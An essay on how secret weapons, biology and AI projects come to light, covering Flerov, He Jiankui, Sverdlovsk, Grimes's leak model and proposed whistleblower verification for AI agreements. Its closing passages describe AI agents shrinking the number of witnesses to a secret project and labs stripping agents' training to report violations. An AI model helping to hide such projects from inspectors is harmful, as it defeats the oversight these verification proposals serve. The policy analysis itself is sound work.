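In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, searched foreign journals for papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. According to Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. He concluded that all three countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project.

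Physicists in the West were holding back their results. *Physical Review* did not print papers on the discovery of plutonium, a bomb material, until 1946, about five years after receiving them (APS News, 2024).

Flerov could infer from the gap that a project probably existed, but he could tell very little about its size. German physicists had gone quiet too, and their project never came close to producing a bomb.

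In this case the trace was a lack of papers. Flerov noticed it, recognised what it meant and reported it in a letter. The Soviet Union did start a bomb programme, but his letter may not have been the main reason. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet spies had reported a huge British and American effort soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and these reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own nuclear scientists. The case is also a warning about detection, because Flerov wanted his government to copy the project, not stop it.

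### The people who knew about He Jiankui

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Any children could pass the changes on to their descendants, and most experts thought the technique was not yet safe enough for this.

Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) takes the figure of 60 people from a list compiled by He's publicist, Ryan Ferrell. Several of them were prominent scientists:

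| Person | What he learned | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, He's former adviser at Stanford | The plan, early on; the pregnancy in April 2018 | Advised against it, then told He to get proper ethical approval; called the pregnancy "quite an achievement" |
| William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist | That He wanted to do the experiment | Tried to slow him down by befriending him |
| Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor | In January 2018, that an ethics panel had approved the plan | Told He for at least half an hour why it was wrong, and assumed he had dissuaded him |
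| Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate | The pregnancy, in April 2018 | Objected by email and asked not to be kept informed |

*American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) reports that Mello remained an adviser to He's company. Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate, attended a meeting in June 2017 where He explained the experiment to couples. *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* (Williams) reports an allegation that Deem also received data on the participants during the trial, but Deem denies it. The geneticist Yu Jun was at the same meeting but says he didn't know that He planned to implant the embryos. "If it's not my business, I pay very little attention," he told *Science*.

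The scientists who objected mostly told He Jiankui himself, as they might with any colleague. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that some defended their silence by saying they had been unsure what he intended. He had encouraged that uncertainty by urging scientists at a July 2017 conference to proceed slowly, without mentioning that he had already begun recruiting couples. By the time Porteus argued with him in January 2018, he had already tried and failed to start one pregnancy. He also had a document stating that a hospital ethics committee had approved the experiment, though the hospital later said the signatures on it were probably forged.

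One person quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) thought the scientists who knew of the experiment had an ethical responsibility to speak up but not a legal one. It was also unclear whom they should tell. No international body existed to receive such a report, and an American professor would have had to work out which Chinese office was responsible. Some local officials may already have known. In a text message that *Science* obtained, He Jiankui wrote that he had discussed when to announce the births with "Mayor Xie", apparently a deputy mayor of a district in Shenzhen. He Jiankui's university and China's health commission said they had known nothing.

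The project became public because He Jiankui had described it in an official Chinese register of clinical trials. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, found the entry and published the news on 26 November 2018, a month after the birth of twin girls. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the work. He Jiankui lost his university post, and a court later sent him to prison for three years.

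Before the twins were born, He Jiankui's project had left a trace, and someone had seen it and recognized what it meant, but nobody had reported it. Action followed quickly once a journalist did. But He Jiankui was unusually easy to catch because he wanted credit for his work and, as MIT Technology Review recounts, had written a manuscript that he tried to publish in *Nature*. A weapons laboratory has no reason to register its experiments.

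### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began falling ill with anthrax, and at least 66 of them died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, a common cause of the disease. American intelligence agencies suspected that anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory in the city.

Outsiders heard of the deaths within a year, but many experts outside government failed to recognize them as a sign of a secret project. They included Matthew Meselson, the biologist who correctly doubted the yellow rain allegations. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet health officials to present their account in the United States, including autopsy evidence, and he and other scientists found it plausible. The accused government had selected that evidence, and the scientists could not check it in Sverdlovsk.

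In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson took a team to the city. Tissue samples that local pathologists had hidden from the secret police showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team also asked families where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. In 1994 Meselson and his colleagues reported in *Science* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory. Meselson's doubts had proved right about yellow rain but wrong about Sverdlovsk, and in both cases it helped to go to the place and collect evidence there.

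The laboratory was part of a programme that broke the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. From about 1973, much of the work was done by Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom knew only about their own part. Western governments began to grasp the programme's scale in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

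Thousands of insiders could see parts of the programme, but for 16 years none gave the West an account of it comparable to Pasechnik's. Reporting meant fleeing the country or risking a charge of treason. Action was slow even after his report. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, and parts of the programme continued until at least 1992.

### How long can a large group keep a secret?

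David Grimes, a physicist, tried to estimate how quickly secrets leak. He wanted to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked Moon landing would soon fall apart. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives the chance that N people will expose a secret within t years as:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

Here p is the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one of N people leaks it within a year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same expression that the model of the unilateralist's curse uses for the chance that at least one person acts. Grimes treats this probability as the average number of leaks per year, and the rest of the formula converts it into the chance of at least one leak over t years.

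He estimated p from three American secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it became public, and calculated p from that. PRISM gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million, based on 30,000 people keeping the secret for six years. The FBI case gave the highest, 245 in a million, based on 500 people over six years.

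These are the chances of exposure within five years:

| People who know | With the lowest p | With the highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

If 1,000 people know about a project, the model therefore only narrows its chance of exposure to between negligible and two in three.

All three cases are secrets that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody knows how many others stayed secret, so the sample may be badly biased. It is like estimating how long light bulbs last from only those that have already burned out. Grimes concedes that this may make his values of p too high. Economists got around the same problem for corporate fraud by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, but no similar event has exposed the world's secret laboratories to scrutiny.

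Another error makes p too low. Grimes counted the National Security Agency's entire staff as keepers of the PRISM secret. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, p would be 100 times as high, and the chance that 1,000 people would expose a secret within five years would rise from 2% to 81%. (Robbins also found a mathematical mistake, but it affects only groups that change in size. Grimes later used a version without it in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.)

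The value of p also depends heavily on what happens to people who talk. If 30,000 people had known the Soviet programme's purpose, the highest p would imply a 99% chance of exposure within five years, and the lowest an 84% chance within 16 years. The lowest p fits the timing of Pasechnik's defection better, though one case can't show which value is right.

A project may continue even after information about it gets out. Hagen notes that during the Tuskegee experiment, the researchers published their results in medical journals. Doctors all over the country could have read them, but the experiment continued until Peter Buxtun, a health service employee, went to the press after his complaints to his managers had failed.

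### Making it a duty to report

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, wanted to make insiders more likely to speak up. He proposed "societal verification" to help enforce a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. Citizens would have the right and the civic duty to report attempted violations in their own country to an international authority, according to a text hosted by LASG, a disarmament group in New Mexico. Scientists and engineers would be especially useful because they are more likely to recognise what a laboratory is making.

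Under a similar rule for gene editing, Quake and Porteus would have known that they had to report He, and to whom. The rule would probably have helped less inside Biopreparat, because treaty protections for people who report their own government depend on that government honouring them. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

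Researchers have recently proposed similar arrangements for international agreements on AI, none of which yet exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for countries to check one another's large AI projects. Three rely on technology in or near the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

One proposed whistleblower programme is designed for a country that watches its own researchers closely. Inspectors would have a secure building near each company, and the company would have to send relevant employees there regularly. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of the conversation. Employees could also use a supervised computer, with its screen hidden from the company's representative, to read what the company had declared about their work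 and tell the inspectors if anything was false. This would help employees who know what their own team did but don't know that their employer is breaking the agreement.

Other proposals focus on protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests offering them asylum and estimates that countries could set up such programmes in less than a year. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cancel any nondisclosure terms that stop people from reporting hidden chips or banned research. It would also let countries inspect a suspected site based on credible information. A whistleblower's report could therefore lead directly to an inspection in another country, which current whistleblower laws do not provide for.

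*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares 28 ways to enforce a ban on some kinds of AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at finding secret projects. Scher points to American securities regulators as a model for rewarding whistleblowers. The regulators pay them 10–30% of the penalties collected and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards could also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can confirm the allegation independently.

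Nobody has tested these programmes on AI. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because a government could involve only a few loyal, closely watched people in a violation. Scher warns that governments could use some of the other methods, such as monitoring researchers' computers, for political repression.

### What would be different for AI

Flerov could learn something from silence because physicists had previously published freely. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret project, and that such a project would stop publication in its field 90% of the time. If publication would stop only 5% of the time without a secret project, silence raises the observer's estimate to 67%. If it would stop 80% of the time anyway, the estimate rises only to 11%. Frontier labs already keep much of their work unpublished, so silence from one of them is closer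 to the second case.

Their computing facilities are much easier to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that a large data centre's cooling equipment is visible in satellite images, and that researchers can estimate the centre's computing capacity from these images, permits and hardware specifications. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that they also use land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. Outsiders can therefore find many large sites without an insider's help. But the cooling equipment doesn't show whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. A government could also put a data centre underground.

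Small experiments leave almost no physical trace. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from China, with less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. A secret team would be easier to notice when it tried to use its ideas in a large model. Many methods that work in small experiments fail at scale, so the team would have to test its ideas on far more chips. Outsiders might also notice that a model was unexpectedly capable, but only if its developer let them use it.

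Building large models has so far involved many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out people such as data centre builders. Many more people worked on these models than knew about He's experiment, but far fewer than worked for Biopreparat. Grimes's figures imply a 1% to 41% chance that a group of 1,254 people would expose a secret within two years. A good whistleblower programme would have to make each of them much more willing to talk.

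AI agents, which can carry out research tasks with little supervision, could reduce the number of people who know about a secret project. If they let a lab cut the project from 1,000 people to 50, the chance of exposure within five years would fall from 66% to 6%, even with the highest p. Agents are also easy to copy, and Scher expects them to be much harder to detect than human researchers.

Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train agents to report violations and refuse to help with them. A lab could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it themselves. Inspectors could also monitor agents much more closely than they could monitor people, since reading every step of an agent's work raises fewer privacy objections, but they would first have to know where the agents were running.
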